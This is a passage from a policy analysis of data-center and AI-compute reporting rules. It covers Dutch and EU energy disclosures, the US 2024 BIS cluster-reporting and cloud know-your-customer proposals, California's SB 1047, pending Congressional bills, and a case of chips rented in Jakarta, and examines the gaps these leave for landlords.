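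The deadline for suing over the 2024 regulation itself has passed, but a court reviewing a refused access request can still decline to apply the secrecy clause if it finds the clause unlawful. Someone whose request the Commission refuses can ask it to reconsider, and then sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. At the end of May, Christiaan van Veen of the Dutch research group Leitmotiv told Jahangir that journalists and campaigners were filing access requests and exploring litigation. Until a court rules against the clause, officials have to treat it as law.

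### What the Dutch forms showed

The Netherlands wrote its national rules before the Commission's regulation took effect. A decree in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2024), required operators to publish their data through an online system by 15 July 2024 and every May after that. By 5 August, the government had posted 29 forms covering 69 sites, 66 of which offered colocation, according to Uptime Institute's *Shaky start for Europe’s EED legislation* (2024).

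The forms posted in 2025, with data for 2024, covered 104 sites, while Leitmotiv estimated that about 160 should have reported. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) found that 27% of the reporting sites, with 48% of the floor space, gave no energy figures. On average, a site that left out its energy use was about two and a half times as large as one that reported it.

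Leitmotiv counted 27 sites that gave no electricity figure and found that US companies ultimately owned 24 of them. The other sites reported using slightly less than 1 terawatt-hour (TWh, or 1,000 GWh) in total, while the Dutch statistics office put the whole sector's use at about five times that.

Microsoft and Google gave the government blank forms or no data, according to Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?*, which summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Green Web Foundation's *An E.E.D. update* found no filing for Google's large site north of Amsterdam and only limited figures for a Microsoft site nearby. Google said it had withheld data because of business confidentiality, as the directive allowed. Microsoft said its reporting met the requirements.

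The Dutch government often had no more data than the public did, because it had told companies that they could leave out anything confidential. The Green Web Foundation had assumed that companies gave the government the missing figures and that the government removed them from the public copies. Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Beantwoording Kamervragen* (2026), an internal briefing for the climate minister, explains that the Commission's regulation required operators to submit everything, even data that the public would never see. It adds that Dutch officials could have updated their instructions in 2025 but wrongly believed that they had to change national law first.

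The minister's answers to parliament, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Klos* (2026), set out a stricter policy. From 2026, operators must submit every figure and mark the confidential ones, which the government will not publish. A blank form counts as a failure to report. The government sends the operator a warning letter with a deadline, and starts the process of imposing a recurring penalty if the operator misses it. The minister declined to demand the figures missing from earlier years because the companies had done what the government asked.

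The minister mentioned no harm from the published forms, such as a lost customer or an attack on a site. Google and Microsoft didn't mention any either in the statements that Techzine quotes. This is only weak evidence that publication is safe, because the companies with the most to lose could leave their figures out.

### What the new labels will add

The EU's new labels will make some information about each site public for the first time. According to Linklaters' summary of the July 2026 draft, they will show the A-to-G grades for PUE and for water used per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, as well as the site's energy sources, whether it supports new energy capacity, how flexibly it can respond to the grid, and how ready it is to reuse waste heat. The database will generate the labels automatically and replace them every year.

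The table compares what different readers would see. The last column follows the July draft.

| Figure | Officials | Public database | Site's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | Each site | National and EU totals | Only through the PUE grade |
| IT energy use | Each site | Only through average ratios | Only through the PUE and water grades |
| Installed IT power | Each site | National and EU totals | No |
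| Water use | Each site | National and EU totals | Only through the water grade |
| Server and storage capacity | Each site, if reported | No | No |
| Tenants' names and capacity | Not collected | No | No |

A grade doesn't show a site's size. A building that uses 12 GWh a year, 10 GWh of it for computing, has a PUE of 1.2 and earns a B. A building that uses 1,200 GWh a year, 1,000 GWh of it for computing, earns the same grade. The computers in the first building draw 1.1 MW on average, while those in the second draw 114 MW, which is enough for a frontier training run.

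AlgorithmWatch found that the Commission's spring 2026 draft largely kept the secrecy clause, and Linklaters lists no change to it in July. If the version the Commission adopted in September also kept it, the figures behind the grades will stay secret.

### Secrecy and outside checking

The Dutch experience only partly supports the Commission's fear that publication would stop operators from reporting. In a presentation on data-center statistics, Swertz (2026) blamed the low Dutch response for 2024 on the publication of individual forms and the lack of an obligation, and said the data would now go only to the Commission. But the number of sites that filed rose from 80 in the first year to 104 in the second, after the first forms went online. Operators kept filing but left out the most useful figures, as the government had told them they could. Nobody knows how many would have refused if the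 law had clearly required them to file everything.

Secrecy did not produce full reporting either. Only about a third of data centers reported for the first EU deadline, although Article 5(5) was already in force. Tenants who distrusted the clause could point to the Dutch website as evidence. A government that wants tenants to believe a promise of secrecy has to ensure that it binds every authority receiving the data.

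Publishing the forms had a clear benefit, however, because researchers could see which companies had left them blank. NRC reported the blank forms on 1 January 2026, members of parliament asked questions within eight days, and the ministry then had to explain its mistake.

Totals alone allow a much weaker check. The Green Web Foundation compared the 4.6 TWh of energy use that German data centers reported for 2023 with a government study's national figure of 20 TWh for 2024, and attributed the difference to sites that had not reported. Those sites may account for much of it, but the 20 TWh also includes small computer installations that didn't have to report, and the totals can't show which companies are missing.

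Outsiders can also misread detailed data. Leitmotiv found that the Dutch sites that reported used about a third of their electrical capacity, and van Veen described them as two-thirds empty. But IT equipment typically draws only about half of its nameplate power, so buildings that were two-thirds full could show the same figure. Because the forms were public, anyone could check the calculation.

Secrecy also left local officials short of information. NRC found that local administrators in North Holland did not know how much power the nearby Microsoft and Google sites used, while authorities there were arguing over the route of a new high-voltage line. Secrecy can hurt companies too. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, van Veen said, residents were angry about the lack of information on a planned Meta data center. Meta abandoned the project, and the national government then banned new hyperscale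 sites in all but two locations.

The new Dutch policy requires operators to file everything and mark what is confidential. This avoids the worst result of the old policy, which left the government itself without data. But a company could mark every field confidential, so an official would have to reject claims that lacked a good reason, which is close to the case-by-case judgment that Irion recommends. For AI reporting, the official could release a multi-tenant building's energy use while keeping the tenants' names and capacities secret. If the building had only one tenant, the official would have to consider withholding the energy figure too.

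A regulator can check some figures without publishing them. The Dutch minister told parliament that grid operators know how much electricity their customers use, and Fieke Jansen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said the operators could share this with the government if it asked. An official could then compare the operator's readings with a landlord's energy report. But the grid operator's meter normally covers the whole site, so the official could not use it to confirm the tenants' names or how the landlord had divided the power among them.

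## The 2024 US proposal to report large computing clusters

The United States started with the computers, unlike the European Union, which started with the building and struggled to learn about the computers inside it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require anyone with a very large cluster of AI chips to report it. Commerce proposed detailed rules in September 2024, but they never took effect. Under those rules, a GPU cloud would have had to report its chips, but its landlord almost certainly would not have.

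### The duty in the executive order

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) set out two reporting duties. The first applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose AI models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

The second duty applied to any company, person or organization that might "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster, which is a group of computers connected closely enough to work on one job. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. This duty is closer to landlord reporting because it covered companies that own chips but develop no AI. It did not extend to the names of customers or to utilization. (A separate provision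 dealt with foreign customers of cloud companies.)

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were networked at over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Major AI developers and compute providers answered, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. So the government has collected this kind of information from the industry at least once.

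### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

The proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024) of September 11, would have replaced the one-time survey with regular reports. A company would have to notify BIS if, within six months, it planned to do either of two things:

- carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster above the size threshold.

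Notices would be due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. A GPU cloud that planned to receive a cluster on December 1 would have to report it by July 15, four and a half months ahead. Under the EU's rules, the same cluster would first affect a landlord's figures in the report due the following May.

The notice would be an email. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The company would have 14 days to finish an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters and could then stop.

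BIS had to ask about at least four topics: training activities and how the company protects them, who owns and possesses the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the results of safety tests, and other information about the models' safety or about risks to national security. The list does not include a cluster's location or computing power, though the order had told Commerce to collect both. The list was only a minimum, so BIS could have added them. It could also have asked a GPU cloud to name its customers or report how busy its chips were, but it did not commit to asking for either.

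The wording also leaves it unclear whether companies must report clusters that already exist. The executive order covered anyone who possesses a cluster, but the proposed regulation covers "coming into possession" of one. BIS wrote in the proposal's introduction that companies that had already developed large clusters would have to file too. But a company that bought all its chips before the rule took effect could still have argued that it had no new activity to report.

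A change of customer would not require a notice under either reading. If CoreWeave's chips at Denton passed from OpenAI to another developer, CoreWeave would have acquired nothing, so BIS would learn of the change only if it asked.

### What 10^20 operations per second means in chips and megawatts

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold is 10^20 divided by one chip's peak rate. For H100s using 16-bit numbers, that is 10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14), or about 101,000 chips. At 1.4 kW each, they need about 142 MW of IT power. The B200 figures use 2.35 kW per chip, as in Epoch AI's estimate for Denton.

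| Chip and number format | Peak rate, trillion operations per second | Chips needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 101,000 | 142 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 50,500 | 71 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 44,400 | 104 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 22,200 | 52 MW |

The threshold could therefore correspond to anything from 52 to 142 MW. Running at 40% of peak performance, a cluster exactly at the threshold would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, whichever chip it used. A cluster a tenth that size could do 10^25 operations in the same time without anyone having to report it.

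BIS did not say which number format to use. It wrote of the "theoretical maximum" for AI training, which suggests the fastest format that companies train with, usually 8-bit today. But a company that trained only in 16-bit could have argued for the slower rate and doubled the number of chips it could own without reporting.

The Denton site shows how much this could matter. Epoch AI estimated that it had about 29,000 B200s at the end of 2025. They could perform 1.3 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit, above the threshold, but only 6.5 × 10^19 in 16-bit, below it. If only the 16,000 GPUs that The Information reported were online, and all were B200s, the site would have been below the threshold in both formats. By Epoch AI's latest estimate, Denton is well above it in both.

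The B200 can also handle 4-bit numbers. If developers trained with them at twice the 8-bit rate, an even smaller cluster, with 11,100 chips and 26 MW, would reach the threshold. BIS did remove one ambiguity in the order, which did not mention sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. Chip makers often advertise the doubled speed that sparsity allows, so a company could not tell which of the two speeds to use. BIS specified the rate "without sparsity".

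### Network speed and split clusters

BIS proposed raising the network threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s and gave no reason. It kept the order's phrase "transitively connected", which means that if machine A has a fast enough link to machine B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if A and C have no direct link. Without this phrase, almost no large cluster would count, because chips normally reach each other through several layers of switches.

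The proposal does not explain how to measure network speed. A server might have eight network ports of 200 Gbit/s each, or 1,600 Gbit/s in total. If BIS counted each port separately, a company could have kept a cluster of any size out of the reports by using more, slower ports.

BIS also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center. The developer that leases 25 MW from each of four landlords could fit about 10,600 B200s at each site, with an 8-bit peak of 4.8 × 10^19 operations per second per site and 1.9 × 10^20 in total. None of the sites would count under the order, but under the proposal they might count as one cluster if they were joined by fast links that qualified as "data center networking", which BIS did not define. With slow links or none, the developer could own nearly twice the threshold capacity and report nothing, whereas a list of its leases would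 show all 100 MW.

### Who possesses a cluster in a rented building

Neither the order nor the proposal defines "acquire", "develop" or "possess", and neither mentions leased buildings. But BIS defines a large-scale computing cluster as "a cluster of computing hardware" above the thresholds, so the duty to report depends on who has the machines.

**The landlord** probably would not have had to file, because it neither buys nor connects the machines and cannot use them. It could be argued that a colocation operator possesses them, since it controls access to the room and some customers have only a license to use the space, rather than a lease that gives them possession of it. Core Scientific, for example, collects license fees from CoreWeave. But controlling the room that holds somebody else's computers is a weak form of possession, and a landlord could reasonably have ignored the rule. It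 would have had to file if it bought the chips itself or seized them from a tenant that stopped paying rent.

**The GPU cloud** is the clearest case. CoreWeave acquires the chips, builds the cluster and controls it, so it would file for Denton.

**The developer** could argue either way about whether it possessed the cluster. If OpenAI rented every chip at Denton for several years and ran its own software on them, it would have much of an owner's control. But it could also say it was buying a service and possessed nothing. Either way, it would have to file if it planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

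CoreWeave and OpenAI could therefore both have filed about the same chips, CoreWeave because it had the cluster and OpenAI because it planned to train a model there. If OpenAI used Denton only for inference or smaller runs, CoreWeave might have been the only one to file. The proposal has no procedure for one company to file on another's behalf, or for matching two filings about one site. If OpenAI was also considered to possess the cluster, BIS could have counted the same computing power twice.

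Law firms differed in how they described the companies that would have to report. Wilson Sonsini expected AI developers and the cloud companies that serve them to report. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* refers to developers and "owners" of models and clusters, while Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) refers to developers and "hardware providers". Commerce's own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described a requirement for "leading AI developers and cloud providers". Each of these descriptions fits CoreWeave but not Core Scientific.

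BIS would have learned an end user's name mainly when the end user filed its own notice. CoreWeave's notice would have described the cluster without identifying who was renting it. The required question about model weights might have revealed a customer indirectly, because a developer's weights sit on the cloud company's storage during training, and BIS could have treated storing them as possession. But the cloud company might not have known that it was storing the weights of a dual-use foundation model.

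The proposal would also have missed some foreign companies. It covered organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and individuals who are US citizens, permanent residents or located in the country. A foreign company with no US subsidiary that leased a US data hall in its own name would not fit the definition. Its landlord would normally fit the definition and would know the tenant's name.

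BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters in 2024, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. The number of companies would probably be higher now. Galaxy has delivered 133 MW to CoreWeave at Helios, which is enough power for a B200 cluster above the threshold in either format.

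A report from the landlord would have helped BIS check these filings. Suppose a GPU cloud that leased 262 MW told BIS that it had only 20,000 B200s there, just under the 8-bit threshold. Those chips would need about 47 MW. If BIS also had the lease, it could ask what the other 215 MW was for.

### Secrecy under the Defense Production Act

BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government ensure American industry can supply the military. Section 705 lets the President demand information from "any person" by regulation or subpoena, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Earlier orders passed this power to Commerce, so BIS could have questioned landlords as well as chip owners. Leases commonly contain an exception for legal requirements, and a landlord that received such a demand could rely on it.

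The law limits the purposes for which BIS can collect information. BIS argued that military suppliers would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know how many US companies were developing them or had the hardware to do so. A list of the largest data-center tenants would serve that purpose fairly well. It would be harder to justify asking for the names of tenants whose computing had no plausible connection to national defense.

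Section 705 forbids the government to publish or disclose any of the companies' answers unless the President determines that keeping them secret is contrary to the national defense. The President could make that determination without asking Congress or the companies. Section 705 still protects the answers more firmly than the EU's secrecy clause, which is open to challenge in court. A single federal agency would have collected the reports, so tenants would not have had to worry about a national government posting them online, as happened in the Netherlands.

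A ban on disclosure does not protect data from theft. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, although its draft had companies report planned clusters by email. It also invited comments on the quarterly schedule and the thresholds by October 11, 2024. It did not ask who should report a cluster that one company owns and another rents.

The power to collect the data also expires unless Congress renews it. Most of the Defense Production Act needs periodic renewal, and section 705 is not among the permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The law was due to expire on September 30, 2025. Congress did not extend it until November, and then only to January 30, 2026. A later extension runs to September 30, 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization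 Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add five years. A lapse would interrupt any reporting program that depended on section 705.

### After the order's revocation

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he ordered White House advisers to immediately review all regulations and other actions taken under the revoked order, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

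Commerce had not finalized the cluster rule by then. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still lists it as a proposal, though it relies on a copy from November 2024. It is unclear whether Commerce ever formally withdrew the proposal, but it is not binding either way. The proposal is easy to confuse with a draft rule on AI chip exports that Commerce dropped in March 2026, which Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes.

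BIS could ask for AI reports again without a new law as long as section 705 is in force. It had planned to collect them through its general survey of American industry, which it later asked to extend and expects to send to 28,000 respondents (Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*). In 2024 it sent out its AI survey 88 days after Biden signed the order. A new administration that wanted a list of large clusters, or of the tenants in large data centers, could probably have a first version within months.

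### Frontier AI bills in 2026

The FRONTIER Act, the leading frontier-AI bill in Congress, has no similar requirement to report large computing clusters. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill has three sponsors from each party and is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

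The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose reporting duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and on the outside organizations that audit them. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department each year and give their names, office addresses, major owners and contact details, but they would not have to list their data centers, chips or computing suppliers. The official in charge could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, although Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December that most of the company's 2026 models were trained with fewer operations than that.

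The lack of location data could make it harder for the Secretary of Commerce to use one of the bill's strongest powers, which is to suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension order would bind the developer and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. A GPU cloud that knowingly kept a forbidden training run going could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. It is less clear whether a landlord that kept supplying power would also be liable. But the Secretary would first have to find out which companies to notify, and the registration form would not help. The auditors of the very largest developers might know, because those developers would have to give them any information they reasonably needed.

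The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as risk disclosure and incident reporting. It defines a developer as a company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, so a state could probably still require a data center landlord that does none of these things to report its tenants. A hyperscaler that both develops models and rents out computing power might challenge such a law.

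Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. It would have independent evaluators register with Commerce, examine AI companies and their models, and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarizes a leaked copy that Politico obtained. The summary describes duties for AI companies and evaluators but none for cluster owners or landlords. That omission is surprising because a month earlier Anthropic had described computing as one of the easiest parts of AI research to verify. Most of the criticism has been about when the government could block a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has since said it will revise the text, according to *Anthropic to revise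 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Bills about data centers themselves come closer. The Data Center Resource Disclosure Act, introduced on July 30, would have Commerce survey the resources that data centers consume, according to AIP's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Mark Warner has proposed a package that would give the government access to frontier models before release and impose taxes and disclosure duties on the data centers that support AI. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* warns that the package would affect data-center operators and their contracts as well as AI developers.

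## Cloud customer verification and the gap for landlords

Eight months before it proposed the cluster rule, Commerce proposed another way to find out who trains large AI models. Cloud companies would verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained such a model. The idea comes from know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to find out who is behind an account. If cloud companies did the same, a regulator might have less need to ask landlords about their tenants. But the proposal would not cover colocation landlords, because they rent out space and power rather than computers.

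### Checking the largest cloud customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US cloud companies verify any customer whose computing passes a threshold. The threshold would start at about the total number of operations used to train GPT-4, which was one of the strongest models at the time. Outside estimates put that total at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations.

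Providers would estimate each customer's operations from billing data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. If a customer rented 10,000 B200s and ran them at 40% of their 8-bit peak, the provider would get the first warning after six days and the second after ten, and the customer would cross the threshold of 2 × 10^25 operations on the thirteenth day. If the provider assumed that the chips ran at full peak, it would count that many operations after five days.

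The count includes experiments as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the training itself, so a developer could cross the threshold before the final run begins.

To pass verification, a company would have to show its registration documents, name its directors, and identify everyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. It would also describe in general terms what the computing was for, and the provider would watch for use that didn't fit the description. Where relevant, the provider would also look into anyone subletting the computing.

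Very little of this information would reach the government, because providers would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile and keep everyone else's records themselves. Signs of high risk might include a place on a US blacklist, strong links to a country of concern, or unclear sources of money. An American developer with well-known owners could therefore train a frontier model without being reported. One suggested warning sign is a request for far more computing than the leading models need, but a developer that asked for only as much as its rivals would not trigger it. This fits poorly with another of Egan and Heim's aims, to show officials which companies are working at the frontier.

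Egan and Heim expected the scheme to affect only a handful of models at first. They also foresaw that better algorithms might force the government to lower the threshold, and that now looks likely. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, providers would have to check a customer who used 715 B200s for 90 days, so they would have many more customers to investigate.

Banking also shows how customers might avoid the checks. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid this. An AI developer could likewise split its work between cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies compare customers, though antitrust law may restrict this. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others.

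Banks mostly ignored their reporting duty from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Compliance with Europe's data-center reporting rules was similarly poor in countries without penalties.

Egan and Heim focus mainly on cloud companies, though they allow for adding hardware suppliers and companies that train on their own machines. They don't discuss landlords. They cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and add that nobody knew how many of these held AI chips. They hoped KYC would help answer that question, but a list of large tenants would be a more direct way to start.

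### The January 2024 proposal

Commerce's proposal was much broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covered US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), rented computing on which customers can run their own software. The proposal set no minimum size. It was partly a response to foreign hackers, who rent American servers for an attack and then quickly move to others.

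Each provider would need a written program for identifying its customers. The provider would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to determine which customers were foreign. It would then verify the identities of those customers and of any foreign individual who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

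Commerce would routinely receive only an annual form, not those records. The form would describe the provider's checks, list its foreign resellers, and give the number of customers and the number of foreign accounts the provider could not verify.

Training runs were the exception. A provider that knew a foreign customer was using its computers to train a large AI model with possible uses in cyberattacks would have to tell Commerce within 15 days. The provider would name the customer and its owners, and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the model's weights. Commerce did not propose how many operations would make a model "large", but planned to publish the technical conditions later and update them.

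The form had no field for the data center where the run would take place. A landlord's report could fill that gap, because it would link the provider to a building.

A US company that resold another provider's computing would also count as a provider. A US provider could use a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran equivalent checks. The reseller would send its training reports to the US provider, which would pass them to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If the US provider knew that the reseller had not fixed a failure in its checks, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship. The definition of a US provider did not cover foreign subsidiaries, so a customer could have avoided the checks by renting from one, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller of its parent's products.

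The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud companies and data centers, told Commerce that the definition of IaaS was so vague that it could cover blogging platforms and cloud storage. It also disputed Commerce's estimate that each customer check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, citing a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on a review. The coalition's strongest evidence was a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee, which found that verifying foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce their abuse of American infrastructure.

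These objections apply less to large AI customers. A hacker may need only a few cheap servers, rented under a false name, while someone who wants thousands of chips normally has to negotiate a contract. The cost of reviews also depends on the number of customers. At the banks' prices, one round would cost a landlord with 20 major tenants at most $90,000, but it could cost a cloud company with a million customers billions.

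In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but advised Commerce to delay requiring reports on AI training until US allies agreed to adopt similar rules.

### When the customer brings its own machines

Under the proposed definition, an IaaS product gives the customer "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" on which it can run software of its choice. The definition almost certainly excludes colocation landlords, even though many of them sell network connections. Commerce explained that it meant services in which the customer does not manage or control the underlying hardware, and a colocation tenant does control the hardware, because it brought the machines.

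A landlord would be covered if it also rented out servers, since Commerce expressly included "bare-metal" servers. An operator that rented empty halls to one company and installed servers to another would have to identify only the server customer, even if the other company used a hundred times as much power.

Commerce did consider colocation, in an example about three companies. Company A, which is American, trains a large model for Company B, which is foreign, on computers in a building owned by Company C. Commerce wrote that A must report the training run and gave C nothing to do. At Denton, CoreWeave would be in A's position and Core Scientific in C's. (CoreWeave would have had no training run to report if its customer there was OpenAI, because OpenAI is American.)

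The example does not cover a foreign developer that leases a hall and installs its own chips. If such a company leased 20 MW from a US wholesale provider, it could run about 8,500 B200s and complete 10^26 operations in about 75 days. No company would be renting computers to it, so nobody would have to verify its identity or report the training. The landlord would know the tenant's name and power use but have no duty to tell anyone. This is the clearest gap that a tenant list would fill.

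### California's version

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have put the duty on whoever operated the machines. Under the bill's text, the operator of a computing cluster would have needed written procedures for any customer using enough computing to train a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill defined a cluster using the same speed threshold as the federal order, 10^20 operations per second.

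The operator would record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. The operator would repeat the check if the customer returned for another job of that size. It would keep its records for seven years and show the state's attorney general what it had done if asked. Unlike Commerce's proposal, the bill covered American as well as foreign customers, but it left the information with the operator until an official requested it.

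"Operates" is clearer than "possesses", the word Commerce later used in the cluster rule. At Denton, the operator would be CoreWeave. A developer that ran its own chips in a leased hall would operate a cluster but have no customer to check. This gap would be smaller than the one in the federal proposal, because the bill regulated developers of covered models directly.

The bill was less clear about how much computing was "sufficient". A customer with a tenth of a qualifying cluster would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, and the text set no time limit. An operator would have had to decide whether to check that customer at the start, after some months, or never.

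The operator also had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train a model, which an analysis for the California Assembly described as part of the know-your-customer requirements. A cloud company can stop one customer's jobs without affecting its other customers. A landlord could cut the power to a hall, but this would stop the work of every customer whose jobs ran there and would probably breach the lease.

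Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could also be dangerous. He did not single out its requirements for computing clusters. California's later AI safety law, SB 53, regulates developers and does not require cloud companies to check their customers.

### Where the law stands

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the January 2024 rule as proposed but not finalized. The rule's reporting requirement for AI training came from a Biden order that President Trump revoked. But its identity checks came from an order Trump signed on the last full day of his first term, so Commerce could still finalize them without a new order.

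BIS, which also runs export controls, does not treat cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company that may not import an advanced chip can therefore often rent one abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for remote use of controlled items and punish violations. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. In late June, the campaign group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

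Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill's controls would apply where the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would not itself require cloud companies to verify customers, but once BIS required a license for certain foreign users, a provider would have to find out who its users were. A landlord would probably not be giving anyone remote access to chips, since the tenant controls the log-ins.

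Some export rules already apply to data centers. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance warning that companies may need a license to supply advanced chips, or to provide services, if they know the chips will train an AI model for a company based in China and the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance gives data-center providers as an example of IaaS companies, which blurs the distinction drawn in the 2024 proposal. An American landlord that knew of such a project could break the law by continuing to serve the tenant, but a landlord would rarely know.

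BIS also gave chip sellers a list of warning signs that month, including a data center that can't or won't confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the chips on order. A landlord can confirm this better than its tenant can, so landlords' capacity figures are already useful for export control.

In January 2026, BIS made it possible to obtain licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 in China. One condition is that the buyer has procedures for keeping out unauthorized remote users. Companies still do the checking. BIS would learn about a particular user from a license application or an investigation, and no official receives a regular list of who rents what.

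### Chips in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 how a Chinese company got access to chips that it could not have imported. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server company in California, which sold 32 server racks containing about 2,300 of them to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat installed the racks in Jakarta and rented them to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The arrangement was apparently legal, since the chips stayed in Indonesia and renting out computing did not count as an export.

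At 2.35 kW per chip, the installation needed about 5.4 MW. It could perform 10^25 operations in four weeks and 10^26 in about nine months.

If Indosat rented the hall and its landlord had to report tenants, the list would show Indosat with 5.4 MW but not INF Tech. The entry would look unremarkable because telecom companies have long rented space in data centers. A regulator that collected information only on tenants above 20 MW would not see even Indosat.

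An official who knew from the sales record that Indosat had bought 32 racks could have used the figures in the landlord's list to check that the chips were in Jakarta and running, and then asked Indosat who was using them. But Indonesia would have had to collect the list and share it.

Commerce's 2024 rule would not have covered the case either. Indosat was not a US provider, and it owned the machines, so it was not reselling an American company's service. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would have had good reason to flag a customer based in Shanghai, but only if Indonesia had adopted the scheme. Of the measures discussed here, the Remote Access Security Act comes closest to covering the arrangement, because US export controls can apply to American chips in other countries.

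### Where the two kinds of report overlap

The table compares a cloud company's check on its customer with a landlord's report on its tenant.

| Item | Cloud company's check | Landlord's report | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company renting the computers | The company renting the hall | Small, because these are usually different companies |
| Ownership | Owners of 25% or more, and anyone in control | The name on the lease, and perhaps a parent or guarantor | Small, and the cloud company's check goes deeper |
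| Purpose | The customer's description, tested against its usage | A guess based on power and cooling | Almost none |
| Capacity | Chips assigned to each customer | Power reserved for the tenant | Two measures of the same machines |
| Usage | Chip-hours and load for each customer | Electricity for the hall | Two measures of the same activity |

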